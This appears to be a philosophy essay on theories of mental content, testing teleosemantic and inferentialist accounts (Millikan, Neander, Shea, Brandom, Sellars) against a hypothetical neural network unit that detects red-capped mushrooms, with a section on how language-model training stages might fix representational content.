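Giving the bacteria a second sense would not remove the difficulty. If they could also find their way down by moving away from light, a state that both senses controlled might represent a lack of oxygen, but it might instead represent "magnetic north or reduced light". This is mainly the problem of which link in the causal chain a state represents, which also arises for a theory based on information alone.

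In 1986 Dretske answered that only creatures that can learn have states with determinate content. If an animal can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing, its state can't represent a fixed list of cues. Barry Loewer objected in 1987 that the list is complete when the animal dies. For U, it is complete when the engineers stop adjusting the weights. Dretske's requirement also seems to rule out errors by senses that work from birth. By 1988 he required learning only for content that explains behaviour. Without the general requirement, the bacteria remain a problem.

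### Frog food or small dark things

A frog darts out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving, and usually catches a fly. Fodor argued that a theory based on selection cannot determine whether the frog's visual state represents flies, food, or small dark moving things. If all the small dark moving things in the frog's pond were flies, he reasoned, snapping at flies would have been exactly as useful as snapping at small dark moving things.

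The standard reply is that two properties can always occur together even though only one helped a trait to spread. Hearts thump whenever they pump, for example, but only the pumping helped them to spread. This answers Fodor's general point, but it doesn't settle the frog case. Ancestral frogs got food by detecting small dark moving things, so both the detecting and the feeding helped their visual systems to spread. In Karen Neander's example, an antelope gene alters haemoglobin, which improves oxygen uptake and so lets the antelope reach higher ground and richer pasture. Selection favoured the gene for all of these effects.

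Millikan's solution is to look at the consumer of a representation, the system that uses it, rather than the producer that makes it. *Teleosemantics* illustrates the difference with monkeys that have three alarm calls. They run into the trees at the first, look up at the second and look down at the third. The monkey that calls is the producer, and those that respond are the consumers. Each call is true in the circumstances that make the response appropriate, so the calls mean leopard, eagle and snake respectively.

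The consumer can also be inside the same animal. A frog's prey-catching system uses the frog's visual state, and this system spread because it fed frogs. It fed them only when there was food where they snapped. The visual state therefore represents frog food, and a frog that snaps at a plastic pellet has made a mistake.

This theory does not require a representation to be reliable. When a beaver slaps its tail on the water, other beavers dive for cover. The slap can mean danger even if most slaps are false alarms, as long as enough beavers have escaped danger by diving. But it could not have come to mean danger if there had never been any. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, considers this kind of restriction a serious flaw. Perhaps nothing is really coloured, and our experiences of colour are all wrong in the same way. She argues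 that the theories of Dretske, Fodor and Millikan all have trouble allowing for this possibility.

Millikan's account also threatens to make contents too detailed. A frog gains nothing from a fly that infects it with a disease, or from snapping at one while a crow stands nearby. Critics have asked why the frog's state does not represent "uninfected food with no crow about". Millikan answers a similar worry about oxygen and gravity, which frogs also need, by saying that only conditions that vary with the representation can be part of its content. But the presence of crows does vary, so this reply may not help there.

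Neander looks instead at the system that produces the representation. Collier's *Seeing Past Causes* summarises Neander's 2017 theory as the claim that a non-conceptual state represents F if and only if its function is to be caused by F. A frog's visual system is not sensitive to how nutritious an object is, so selection could not have favoured it for responding to nutrition. Selection favoured it for responding to small, dark, moving things, so those are what the state represents. A frog that snaps at a pellet therefore makes no mistake. Errors are still possible, since frogs with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, will snap at an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs.

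Neander adds a second condition to explain why the state represents an object and not the light reaching the eye. If selection favoured a system for responding to both, its state represents the one it responds to by means of responding to the other. The frog responds to small dark objects by responding to patterns of light, and not the reverse, so its state represents the objects.

### Two verdicts on U

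On Millikan's theory, U represents poison. U's consumer is the part of the network that turns activations into a verdict, and training strengthened that part's use of U because mushrooms were poisonous often enough when U fired. On Neander's theory, U represents red caps, because training could not have made U respond to whether a mushroom is poisonous, which has no effect on U.

The two contents imply different errors, and neither makes U right whenever the other does:

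| Mushroom | U | If U represents poison | If U represents red caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edible, red cap | fires | wrong | right |
| Poisonous, brown cap | silent | wrong | right |
| Poisonous, brown cap with a red leaf on it | fires | right, by luck | wrong |

Even a theory based only on the producer might not favour red caps over poison. Collier contrasts Neander's version with one on which a state's function is to covary with F rather than to be caused by it. U covaries with poison, though imperfectly, so on the second version training could perhaps have given U the function of covarying with poison.

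Paul Pietroski imagined a species called the kimu to show what he thinks is wrong with Millikan's approach. The kimu were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a brain state that red things cause. These kimu enjoy the sensation, so they climb a hill each morning to see the red sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spread only because of this protection. On Millikan's theory, the brain state represents the absence of snorf. Yet a kimu with the mutation may never have seen a snorf, and it would walk eagerly into a crowd of them if someone planted a red flag there.

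Millikan accepts this result. She says we should distinguish what a state represents from the properties that cause it. A tortoise could never think of something as food if its states represented only their causes, since nobody can see that a plant is nutritious. Neander replies that vision scientists assume the brain represents visible features first, and only later what it infers from them.

Neander's reply suits U quite well. A researcher who describes U as a detector of red caps can predict how it will respond to a red leaf, while one who describes it as a poison detector will get that case wrong. But the network's final verdict is presumably about poison, even though it is no more sensitive to poison than U is. Neander offers her theory only for sensory and perceptual states, so we would need another theory for the verdict, or a way to build its content from simpler contents.

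*Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists more than a dozen attempts to settle what the frog represents and reports a consensus that none is convincing. David Papineau accepts that there may be no answer for an animal without separate beliefs and desires. If he is right about frogs, it's hard to see why U would be different.

### Success at a task

Harding draws on Nicholas Shea's 2018 account, which combines information with a broader notion of function. Shea starts with a task function, which is a robust behaviour that selection or learning has stabilised. The states of the system's parts correlate with many things, but the system can use a correlation only if it holds over a range of cases for a single reason, not by coincidence. A part represents the condition whose correlation with it explains how the system performs the task without relying on some further correlation.

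Training stabilised the network containing U for the task of separating poisonous mushrooms from edible ones. U's correlation with poison directly explains why the network gets most of the photographs right. Its correlation with red caps explains this only if we add that red caps tend to go with poison. So on Shea's account, U seems to represent poison, as it does on Millikan's. But if red caps and poison went together only by coincidence in the training photographs, U would not qualify as representing poison. One test is whether U still helps the network classify new photographs.

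On this account, a state's content depends on the task as well as on how the state behaves. If a second network had learned to sort mushrooms by the colour of their caps, it might contain a unit that fired at the same photographs as U but represented red caps. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, make a similar point about evidence that the internal structures of large models converge as the models grow. Even if two models treat the same pairs of inputs as similar, that does not establish what either represents. They ask whether it makes sense to assess content without a specific task.

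Shea's account also counts more cases as errors than Neander's does. If we sent the network photographs from a wood where every red-capped mushroom was edible, U would work as it always had, but the rest of the network would respond wrongly every time U fired. Harding calls this environment uncooperative and counts the case as misrepresentation on Shea's account, while philosophers sympathetic to Neander's view usually deny that there is any misrepresentation.

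### When training has two stages

What a state in a language model represents may depend on which stage of training gave the state its function. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Engineers then tune the model, often by asking people to rate its answers and adjusting the weights to favour the kinds of answer the raters prefer.

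Imagine a feature, V, that is active when a text mentions a poisonous mushroom. In pretraining, V might help to predict words such as "toxic" and "liver". *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that pretraining adjusts a model according to how probable a word is given the preceding words. If every book wrongly described some harmless species as deadly, V would be more useful for predicting text by being active for that species too. Its function after pretraining would seem to concern what people write about mushrooms rather than the mushrooms themselves.

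Tuning may change this. According to the same paper, human raters reject some answers because of what they mean, such as false ones, so a tuned model can acquire the task of tracking the truth. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, also think tuning can give a model functions that involve the world. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) finds some promise in their proposal and agrees that it is hard to find such a function in pretraining alone.

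But a rater can only reward what she believes to be true. If she has read the same mistaken books, she will prefer the answer that calls the harmless species deadly. Someone who accepts Millikan's theory could reply that a function does not require perfect conditions. It may be enough that raters were often right and that the model's answers earned high ratings because they were true.

Even if tuning gives the model a new task, V may not have a new function. Biologists face a similar problem with penguins, whose flippers evolved from wings that selection had favoured for flight. On one version of the historical theory, recent selection determines the function, including selection that merely removes harmful mutations. On this view, V's function would change if tuning left V in place because it helped the model give true answers, but not if V survived only because tuning hardly changed the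 relevant weights. To tell which had happened, researchers would need to know how V affected the ratings during tuning, as well as what it does in the finished model.

Harding also questions whether picking up a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to the model's weights, counts as stabilising a behaviour. If it doesn't, a model may perform a task well even though no training gave it that task as a function.

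### Swampman and the accidental network

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning struck a swamp and, by coincidence, produced an exact physical duplicate of him. The duplicate, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house and talks to his friends, who notice no difference. But Swampman has no evolutionary history and has never learned anything, so on a historical theory no part of him has a function. It follows that he has no beliefs and that nothing he says is true or false, which many people find hard to accept.

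Similarly, suppose a computer fault filled a file with random numbers that happened to match the weights of the mushroom network. This accidental network would sort the photographs exactly as the trained one does, but its copy of U would represent nothing. A downloaded copy of the trained network also has the same weights, but its U does represent a category, because those weights result from the original training.

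Dretske replied by imagining that a storm in a junkyard assembles a duplicate of his old Toyota Tercel, except that the needle of its fuel gauge doesn't move with the amount of petrol in the tank. Although we are inclined to say that the gauge is broken, he sees no basis for saying that it fails to work, because nobody designed it to do anything. If we can give up our first reaction to the gauge, he suggests, we can also give up our first reaction to Swampman.

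The reply is more convincing for gauges than for people. If Swampman has the same experiences as Davidson, things seem to him to be a certain way, and that already seems to be content. Dretske avoids the problem by denying that Swampman has experiences, which many people will find just as hard to accept. The accidental network raises this difficulty only for someone who already thinks the trained network has experiences.

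Millikan and Neander argue that our reactions to imaginary cases cannot decide the matter. A liquid that looked and tasted like water but had a different chemical make-up would not be water, even if everyone called it that. History may determine whether something is a thought, just as chemistry determines whether something is water. Fodor objected that science should classify things by what they can cause, which would put Swampman's states in the same category as Davidson's. But biologists don't always classify things this way. They still count the failed kidneys of someone on dialysis as kidneys, although they can no longer filter blood adequately.

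Shea's view conflicts less with our intuitions. As Landau and Keren explain, Shea agrees that Swampman has no settled content when he first appears, but holds that Swampman acquires it as he interacts with his surroundings and learns from feedback. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* observes that even people who credit Swampman with thoughts hesitate to do so if he appears in a world where the light is chaotic and his skills match nothing around him. This suggests they are responding partly to how well he would get on, which is close to what Shea thinks matters. The accidental network would acquire content in the same way if someone trained it further, but not if its weights never changed.

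### Ramsey's relays

William Ramsey argued in 2007 that a state may not be a representation even if it has the right history. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, explains that Ramsey separates what gives a representation its content from what makes a state function as a representation, and thinks philosophers have neglected the second question. Scientists often call a state a representation because some condition reliably activates it, but Ramsey regards such a state as a mere receptor. Our immune system reacts reliably to infections, but we don't say that its role is to represent them. If every receptor were a representation, the theory that thinking involves representations would become the "remarkably boring thesis" that it involves states that particular conditions activate.

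*Representation Re-construed* lists some absurd consequences that Ramsey draws from the receptor notion. Smoke would represent fire, rusting iron would represent water and oxygen, and a gun's firing pin would represent whether someone had pulled the trigger. Dretske's later account excludes the smoke and the iron, since nothing recruited them for what they indicate. The firing pin is harder to exclude, because its reliable connection with the trigger is part of the reason it is there. A pin that struck at random would be useless, so Dretske could not easily say that gunmakers include it only because it strikes the cartridge. Yet the pin only passes on a push, and Ramsey thinks the same is true of receptors in the brain.

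*Representation Re-construed* agrees that these consequences are absurd, but doubts that cognitive scientists mean anything so minimal by a receptor. *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* (2023) surveyed 736 psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers, who read about brain activity that responded to pictures of faces and other things. They were unsure which kinds of activity involved representation, and preferred causal descriptions, such as that the brain "responds" to a face. It therefore seems unlikely that most researchers consistently apply a richer notion, though individual theories may well contain one.

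Robert Rupert denies that a scientific term has to match the everyday one. In his view, a detector can be a genuine mental representation if it is part of a cognitive system. This excludes the firing pin, since a gun is not a cognitive system. Whether it includes U depends on whether a network that sorts mushrooms is a cognitive system, and that question is at least as hard to decide as whether U represents anything.

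Shea's account suggests a different reply. If we say only that red pixels make U fire and that U's firing moves the output towards "poisonous", we haven't explained why the network is right about 190 of the red-capped mushrooms and wrong about 40. To explain that, we need to mention poison, which is outside the network and has no effect on it. Ramsey could agree but reply that a correlation and a history of training together explain the result, without the further claim that U is about poison. If U has only one fixed effect, as the firing pin does, it is difficult to say what that claim would explain.

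## Serving as a premise: the account of Sellars and Brandom

On Sellars and Brandom's account, a response applies a concept only if it can serve as a premise, which means that whoever makes the response can draw conclusions from it. When a forager decides that a mushroom is poisonous, for example, what he does next depends on what else he believes and wants. He might throw it away or warn his children, or he might keep it to poison the rats in his cellar. A firing pin's response has no such range of effects, and Sellars and Brandom think this is roughly the difference between merely responding and applying a concept.

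Brandom has an argument for this, which we can set out in four steps:

1. Everything responds differentially to something, so responding differentially is not enough for applying a concept.
2. Applying a concept to a thing means describing it, and a description, unlike a label, tells us something about the thing.
3. What a description tells us is what follows from it.
4. So a response applies a concept only if something follows from it, that is, only if it can serve as a premise.

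Hardly anyone thinks that rusting iron applies concepts. The example shows that applying a concept takes more than a response, but not what else it takes. Brandom uses the difference between labelling and describing to explain the further requirement.

### The grivey wand

Suppose someone hands you a wand and tells you that its light comes on if and only if you point it at something grivey. The light comes on for the loudspeaker and the cat, but not for the microphone or the dog. You can sort things into grivey and not grivey, perhaps without error, but you have no idea what you have found out about the cat. Brandom concludes that you can label things "grivey" but can't describe them as grivey, because nothing follows from the label.

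Brandom compares this to clearing out an attic full of boxes with red, yellow and green stickers. At first you know only that boxes with the same colour sticker have something in common. Then you learn that the owner put red stickers on boxes to discard, green on boxes to keep, and yellow on boxes she hadn't decided about. For Brandom, a description is a classification that has consequences, so the stickers describe the boxes once you know what follows from each colour.

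The parrot that squawks "That's red" is in much the same position as the owner of the wand. It doesn't know that red things are coloured, or that a red thing can't be green all over. But "coloured" follows from "red" whether or not the parrot knows it, so the argument also needs the assumption that a description must inform whoever gives it. This seems fair, because a messenger who recites a sentence in a language he doesn't speak may inform his listeners but hasn't described anything himself.

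Some conclusions do follow from calling something "grivey". If the cat is grivey, it has something in common with the loudspeaker, and the light will probably come on again if I point the wand at the cat tomorrow. Brandom could answer that these conclusions only repeat the conditions under which we apply the label. I think he would be right, but his answer suggests that labels and descriptions differ in degree. Someone who discovered that grivey things always float, for example, would have begun to form a concept.

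A more serious objection is that you may be ignorant simply because nobody has told you which property "grivey" stands for. Fodor and Lepore (2001), in *Brandom's Burdens*, side with philosophers who hold that having the concept of F is being able to think about F-ness as such, and who don't explain this ability in terms of inference. On that view, to describe a thing is to say that it has a certain property, and what follows from its having that property is a separate matter.

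The wand example can't settle this dispute. If the wand's maker told you that it detects things that have been in the kitchen, you would learn which property "grivey" stands for, but you could also start drawing conclusions, for instance that the cat may have eaten the fish. It is hard to imagine someone knowing which property the wand detects without being able to draw any conclusions from it. So even if Fodor and Lepore are right about what a description tells us, Brandom may be right that nobody can describe things without being able to draw conclusions.

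Brandom also thinks it makes no difference whether a response was learned or innate, or whether it is to one property or a complicated combination of them. A system that learned to respond to everything red, round and not shiny would have only a compound label unless something followed from applying it. Training produced U, the unit that fires at red-capped mushrooms, and U presumably combines the outputs of earlier units that respond to edges and colours. U's training helps to determine what it represents on a teleosemantic theory, but on Brandom's theory neither the training nor the combination would make U's firing a description.

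### Circumstances and consequences of application

Brandom takes from the philosopher Michael Dummett the idea that every contentful expression has both circumstances and consequences of application. The circumstances are the situations in which it is right to apply the expression, and the consequences are what follows from applying it. For "red", the circumstances include the presence of a red thing in good light, and the consequences include that the thing is coloured.

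Two sentences can be appropriate to use in the same circumstances but have different consequences. Brandom's example is "I will write a book about Hegel" and "I foresee that I will write a book about Hegel". If we adjust the meaning of "foresee" slightly, a person is entitled to say one exactly when he is entitled to say the other. But it follows from the first, and not from the second, that lightning won't kill him in the next minute. The sentences therefore differ in meaning, and a theory based only on when people are right to use them would not capture the difference.

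The forager who recognises poisonous mushrooms only by their red caps is a similar case. He is disposed to say "poisonous" and "red-capped" at exactly the same photographs, but he goes on differently:

| What he says | What sets it off | What he concludes |
|---|---|---|
| "Red-capped" | a red cap in view | it isn't brown; it will be easy to spot in the grass |
| "Poisonous" | a red cap in view | nobody should eat it; anyone who has eaten it needs a doctor |

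His 40 false alarms are errors because he drew the conclusions in the second row, and they were false of those 40 mushrooms. To apply the same approach to U, we would look at what happens after it fires. So far we know only that the output moves towards "poisonous", which it would do whether U represented poison or red caps.

In *Inferentialism and Some of Its Challenges*, Brandom (2007) ties the meaning of words like "red" to the world as well as to other words. The meaning of "red" includes the fact that one may say "red" on seeing something red, so someone who knew only that scarlet things are red and that red things are coloured wouldn't yet know what it means. Brandom rejects hyperinferentialism, his name for the view that every concept is defined only in terms of others, though a critic might suspect this account of implying it. That view may be true of logical words such as "and",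 which we can define by saying what we may infer "P and Q" from and what we may infer from it.

The consequences can also be actions rather than further statements. Brandom imagines a culture in which white is the colour of death and people go straight from seeing something white to avoiding it. He still counts that step as an inference in a broad sense, because they endorse it by using their concept.

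### Inferences that need no logic

Sellars gives two examples of the kind of inference he thinks matters. From "Pittsburgh is to the west of Princeton" we may infer "Princeton is to the east of Pittsburgh", and from "Lightning is seen now" we may infer "Thunder will be heard soon". He calls these material inferences. They are good because of the content of words like "west" and "lightning", not because of the logical form of the inferences.

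Sellars regards as dogma the usual view that such inferences leave out a premise. On that view, adding "If lightning is seen now, thunder will be heard soon" gives the second example the form "P; if P then Q; so Q", which is valid whatever P and Q are. Brandom asks what we gain by crediting everyone who expects thunder with a hidden grasp of "if", when they need only tell good inferences of this sort from bad ones. He also mentions Lewis Carroll's point that if every inference needed the premise that it is allowed, the inference from the enlarged set of premises would need another such premise, and so on without end.

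Brandom also argues that we can define formal validity in terms of material inference but not the other way around. An inference is good because of its logical form if it is good and replacing its non-logical words can't make it bad. "Rex is brown and Rex is a dog, so Rex is a dog" stays good whatever we put in place of "Rex", "brown" and "dog". The inference from lightning to thunder turns bad if we replace "thunder" with "trumpets".

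So a creature could apply concepts without being able to use "if" or "not". Brandom regards using these words as a higher achievement. Someone who can say "If the mushroom is poisonous, the dog will be ill" can explore what would follow from a description without endorsing it. A creature that can't do this might still treat one classification as a reason for another, and Brandom thinks this is enough to make it rational in a minimal sense. We therefore can't conclude that U fails to apply a concept just because its network has no logical vocabulary.

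If having a concept means being able to draw some conclusions from it, and the conclusions involve other concepts, then nobody can have just one. Brandom says that a grasp of only one concept would be like "the sound of one hand clapping". He also infers that no language could consist entirely of reports of what its speakers observe, because these would be reports only if speakers could also use some of the words in conclusions. Every word in a language might still have a use in observation, as long as some also have a use in inference, so a language doesn't need words like "quark", which we can apply only as the result of an inference.

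I am less sure that this follows if practical consequences are enough on their own. Suppose a creature could classify things only as to be avoided, and the only consequence was that it avoided them. Its classification would have a consequence, but the creature would apparently have no other concepts. Brandom would probably reply that "to be avoided" already involves concepts of action, or that the creature is only responding.

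### Two components of observation

On Brandom's reading, Sellars's theory of observation has two components. The first is a reliable disposition to respond, which an observer of red things shares with the parrot. The second is that her response has a place in what Sellars called the "game of giving and asking for reasons". By saying "That's red", she endorses a claim that other people can use as a premise, and she may have to give reasons for it if they challenge her. A claim can therefore serve as a conclusion as well as a premise, and Brandom (2018) defines having content as being able to play both roles. Her report is noninferential because she didn't reason her way to it, but on this theory it would have no content if she couldn't use it in reasoning.

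Sellars's story about a tie shop, which Brandom retells, shows how someone can be disposed to make a claim without endorsing it. John, who sells ties, can reliably tell the green ones from the blue ones. Then the shop gets electric lighting, and he finds that ties he calls green indoors often turn out to be blue in daylight. He is still disposed to call them green, but he learns to resist doing so. Eventually he says "It looks green", which on Sellars's account expresses the disposition and withholds the endorsement. This would also explain why he can't be wrong about how a tie looks to him, since he hasn't claimed that it is green.

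U can't hold back in this way. Under a red lamp, it would fire at a brown mushroom just as it does at a red one in daylight. In a larger network, other units could detect the lamp and stop U's firing from affecting the output. That would resemble what John does, but we would still need a reason to call it withholding endorsement and not just a more complicated response.

According to Brandom, when someone who knows the parrot is reliable infers from its squawk that something red is nearby, her premise is the fact that the parrot squawked. She might reason in the same way from the fact that a photocell switched on. If John tells us that a traffic light is red, we can reason from the fact that he said so, for instance to the conclusion that he has a clear view of the light. But we can also reason from what he said, and conclude that the traffic should stop. The botanist who monitors U reasons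 from the fact that it fired, as she might with a photocell, so her inferences don't make the firing a premise for the network.

### "To be discarded"

The stickers in the attic had only practical consequences, and Brandom accepted that they described the boxes. This seems to make it easy for U to count as describing something. Suppose its network runs a sorting machine at a cannery. When U fires, the output moves towards "poisonous" and an arm sweeps the mushroom into a bin. We might say that U has described the mushroom as one to be discarded.

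But if any effect counted as a practical consequence, the bend in a thermostat's metal strip would count as describing the room as needing heat, and Brandom is clear that thermostats don't apply concepts. He also discusses Hegel's remark that an animal takes something to be food by falling upon it and eating it up, but he doesn't think this is yet a cognitive matter. Elsewhere, however, he includes fleeing, pursuing and consuming among the practical consequences that a classification can have.

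I think these remarks are consistent, because eating is itself the response in Hegel's example, while in the other case a prior classification makes eating appropriate. Brandom illustrates this with a piece of fruit. If it is a raspberry and red, we can conclude that it is ripe and therefore, in the right circumstances, that we may eat it. We couldn't conclude this from either fact alone.

Similarly, someone clearing the attic might see a red sticker on a box but keep the box because she remembers that her passport is inside. She has still understood the sticker. But if the arm at the cannery fails to move when U fires, we would look for a fault in the machine. Nothing in the example so far suggests that U's firing makes it appropriate for the network to discard the mushroom, rather than merely causing it to do so.

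### The chicken-sexers

Philosophers often tell a story, which may or may not be true, about people who can sort newly hatched chicks by sex very quickly without knowing how they do it. Suppose one of them is new to the job and believes she is only guessing, though she is almost always right. She picks up a chick, feels inclined to say "male", and is right. Does she know that it is male?

In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Sellars held that an observation report expresses knowledge only if it has a certain authority, which comes from its reliability. If someone says "This is green" in normal conditions, people can infer that something green is there. But Sellars added that the speaker must know that her own reports are reliable in this way. The new chicken-sexer doesn't know that her inclination to say "male" is a sign of male chicks, so on his account her report doesn't express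 knowledge.

Sellars made this demand as part of an attack on what he called the Myth of the Given. *Sellars and the Myth of the Given* describes a version of the myth on which we know certain facts without inference, and knowing them presupposes no other knowledge. Sellars accepted that we know some facts without inference, but denied that we could know them if we knew nothing else. His main example of the other knowledge required is knowledge of our own reliability.

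The demand seems to lead to a regress. To learn that she is reliable about green things, a person would need to have observed that things she called green were green. But she couldn't have known this by observation unless she already knew she was reliable. Sellars answered that she can now remember that those things were green, even if her responses didn't yet amount to knowledge then. This avoids the regress, although it is strange to think that she remembers something she didn't know at the time.

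Brandom requires less, allowing that the chicken-sexer, like his pottery expert, may know she is right without being able to give a reason. How reliable she is, though, depends on where we assess her, as it did for the driver among the barn facades. Brandom thinks people who know without being able to give reasons must be exceptions, because nobody could make claims in a community where people never gave reasons.

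Sellars and Brandom both require the chick sexer to understand the word "male". She must know, for instance, that a chick she calls male will never lay an egg. We could perhaps train a pigeon to peck a button whenever it saw a male chick, and it might be as accurate as she is. Brandom would say that the pigeon has no concept of a male, because it can't conclude anything from its response.

| | Responds reliably | Can draw conclusions from the response | Knows that it is reliable |
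|---|---|---|---|
| Pigeon | yes | no | no |
| Owner of the grivey wand | yes | hardly any | yes |
| New chicken-sexer | yes | yes | no |
| Experienced chicken-sexer | yes | yes | yes |

A person can therefore know that her reports are reliable without being able to draw conclusions from them, and vice versa. The owner of the wand knows that her label is reliable because she trusts what its maker told her, but she doesn't know what she is saying about the cat. The new chicken-sexer knows what she is saying about the chick but not that she is reliable. Sellars's demand that a reporter know she is reliable concerns when a report is knowledge, and the argument about labels and descriptions doesn't depend on it. We can therefore ask whether U's firing serves as a premise without requiring the network to know how reliable U is.

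### Which inferences?

Brandom holds that the content of "dog" comes from its role in inference, but people can draw countless conclusions from the fact that something is a dog. Fodor and Lepore argue that he has no principled way to say which of these conclusions contribute to that content.

On the traditional view, only analytic inferences count toward having a concept. These are good purely because of what the words mean, as the inference from "dog" to "animal" may be. But Brandom can't use meaning to pick out the relevant inferences, because he wants to explain meaning in terms of inference. Material inferences make the problem worse. The inference from lightning to thunder is good because of how the atmosphere works, not because of any rule of language, and many other good inferences about lightning remain undiscovered. Fodor and Lepore say that if we had to master every good inference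 about lightning to have the concept, only God would have any concepts.

Brandom discusses two answers to the question of which inferences contribute to a concept. Sellars counted only those that would remain good if circumstances were different. The inference from being copper to melting at 1083.4°C passes this test and so contributes to the concept of copper, since any coin would have that melting point if the mint had made it of copper. Even if every coin in my pocket is copper, the inference from being in my pocket to being copper contributes nothing, because a nickel coin wouldn't become copper if I put it there. W. V. Quine's answer is to count all good inferences and give up on dividing them into those that depend on meaning and those that depend on fact. Brandom thinks both answers are workable and adopts a version of Quine's.

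Fodor and Lepore (2007), in *Brandom Beleaguered*, reply that Sellars's test counts too much as part of a concept. If a train due at six hasn't come by ten past, we may say that it would have arrived by now if it had been on time. That claim is about what would have happened in different circumstances, but it surely isn't part of the concept of a train. If we count only laws of nature, every discovery of a law would change our concepts. Fodor and Lepore think the people who discovered the specific gravity of water obviously discovered something about water, rather than starting to talk about something else. Brandom accepts that concepts change with our view of the laws and doesn't find this troubling.

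Brandom has a better reply to the remark about God. He distinguishes what someone commits herself to by using a concept from how much of it she understands. If I call a coin copper, my claim is true only if the coin melts at 1084°C and not at 1083°C, even if I have never heard of a melting point. I need to master only some of the inferences to have the concept. Fodor and Lepore could fairly ask how many, and why the concept I have partly mastered is that of copper and not some other reddish metal.

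This objection is to the claim that what a description tells us is what follows from it. We may be unable to say exactly which inferences count. But the parrot can't draw any conclusions from "red", so it fails the test whichever inferences we choose, and we may not need a precise boundary to recognise such a clear case. The lack of a boundary is a bigger problem for a network. If researchers found that a feature supported three sensible conclusions but not ten others, Brandom's theory wouldn't settle whether that was enough for the concept of poison.

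### If everything contributes

Quine's answer leads to holism, the view that the content of each claim depends on all the claims its user is committed to. The physicist Ernest Rutherford thought that electrons orbit the nucleus. According to holism, if he drew different conclusions from "electron" than we do, he meant something different by it, and it is hard to see how we could disagree with him about electrons. Whiting, in *Meaning holism and De Re Ascription*, notes that philosophers on both sides usually think the only way to avoid this problem is to separate the inferences that determine meaning from the rest. Brandom tries to avoid it without separating them.

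One of Brandom's replies is that Rutherford and we are talking about the same things even if we say different things about them. Another is that understanding someone doesn't require having the same idea in our heads. Suppose you see an animal in the distance, say "That's a deer", and raise your gun. I know it is a horse. I can work out what you will do from what you believe, and what you are likely to hit from what I believe. Brandom thinks understanding consists in being able to move between the two points of view in this way. He compares it to a couple who share a dance although each makes different steps.

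Brandom also suggests that Rutherford's inferences may be similar enough to ours, since we would all apply "electron" on seeing lightning and avoid a wire that carries a large flow of electrons. Fodor and Lepore reply that saying "electron" when there is a flash isn't the same as applying the word to the flash, and that Brandom can't assume it is without relying on the notion of meaning he wants to explain. They add that he can't appeal to speakers' talking about the same things unless he first explains, without circularity, what it is for a word to be about something.

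The reply about the deer seems to me the most successful, because it describes something people do. But it relies on keeping track of two people's beliefs, so it would be hard to apply to two neural networks whose beliefs, if they have any, are what we are trying to find out. Suppose engineers train a second network to sort mushrooms, and it contains a unit that fires at the same photographs as U but affects the later layers differently. On the holistic version of Brandom's account, the two units would differ in inferential role, and U's own role could change with further training. A researcher who accepted this version couldn't say that two networks had exactly the same concept merely because the same inputs activated a unit in each.

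Holism gives us reason to doubt that the meaning of a description is *everything* that follows from it, but no reason to think that something can describe when nothing follows from it. A less ambitious theory could hold that something other than inference, such as a causal history, determines which concept a person is using, but that she still needs some inferences to use it at all.

### Pet fish

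Fodor and Lepore also object that this account of content has trouble explaining how we understand sentences we have never met before. The usual explanation is that a sentence's meaning depends on the meanings of its words and how they are put together. They argue that neither inferential roles nor abilities to use concepts combine in this way. You might be able to recognise good examples of pets and of fish without knowing how to recognise a good example of a pet fish.

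Brandom partly agrees with Fodor and Lepore. If an apple is ripe and is a Macintosh, it follows that it is red, but neither fact alone implies this. We can learn that ripe Macintoshes are red only by looking at apples. Brandom concludes that languages are less compositional than Fodor and Lepore believe. He thinks that what we know about a word tells us which inferences still hold when we substitute one expression for another, and that this helps us begin to understand any new sentence. Fodor and Lepore answer that any speaker of English already knows what "apples are red" means, and that we look at apples to find out whether it is true.

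McCullagh (2004), in *Do inferential roles compose?*, uses Brandom's idea of substitution to argue that an inferential theory can satisfy even the strict requirement Fodor and Lepore have in mind. If he is wrong, inferential role can't be all there is to content, but that would be compatible with the weaker claim that a response needs some role in inference before it applies a concept.

### Rules that mention themselves

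Brandom takes the definition of "and" as a model for other concepts. Anyone committed to P and to Q is thereby committed to "P and Q", and anyone committed to "P and Q" is committed to P and to Q. Fodor and Lepore point out that this definition uses the word "and". Nobody could learn the concept from the definition, because understanding the definition requires the concept.

The obvious response is that people only need to behave in accordance with the rule, not state it to themselves. Fodor and Lepore reply that there is then no fact about which rule it is, because behaviour that fits one rule also fits every equivalent rule. So the inferentialist can treat having a concept as knowing a rule, which is circular, or as acting in accordance with a rule, which doesn't single one out.

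Brandom's 2007 reply to his critics leaves out this argument. I suspect that he could accept the second option. Rules that are equivalent in the relevant sense allow exactly the same inferences, so they would give a concept the same inferential role. The fact that we can't choose between them would matter only if the content of "and" depended on one particular way of writing the rule, and a philosopher who counts all good inferences has no reason to say that it does. He would still have to explain the difference between behaviour that happens to fit a rule, as a stone's behaviour fits many rules, and behaviour that is correct or incorrect by it.

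This argument challenges the view that inference completely explains what it is to have a concept. It does not dispute that a description must be informative to the person who gives it. We can also tell that a person reasons with "and" before we decide which formula best fits her reasoning.

### Learning a first language

Sellars thought that to grasp a concept is to master the use of a word. Fodor and Lepore ask how a child could do this. The natural explanation, that she notices how adults talk, guesses what they mean and tests her guesses, assumes that she already has thoughts. If thoughts get their content from public language, we have to explain how she learns her first language without crediting her with any thoughts, and Fodor and Lepore say they have never come across a philosopher who has done so.

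The requirement that concepts come in groups seems to make it even harder to explain how a child learns them, because she can't begin with one concept and add the next. Sellars recognised this problem, and held that children spend a long time acquiring separate habits of response, which become concepts only when enough of them are in place. He later added that the adults who train a child follow rules about how she ought to respond, and that she can come to respond that way without knowing the rules. A toddler who says "hot" near a stove may at first only be responding as a trained parrot would. Later she refuses her soup because it is hot, and asks whether the bath is hot too.

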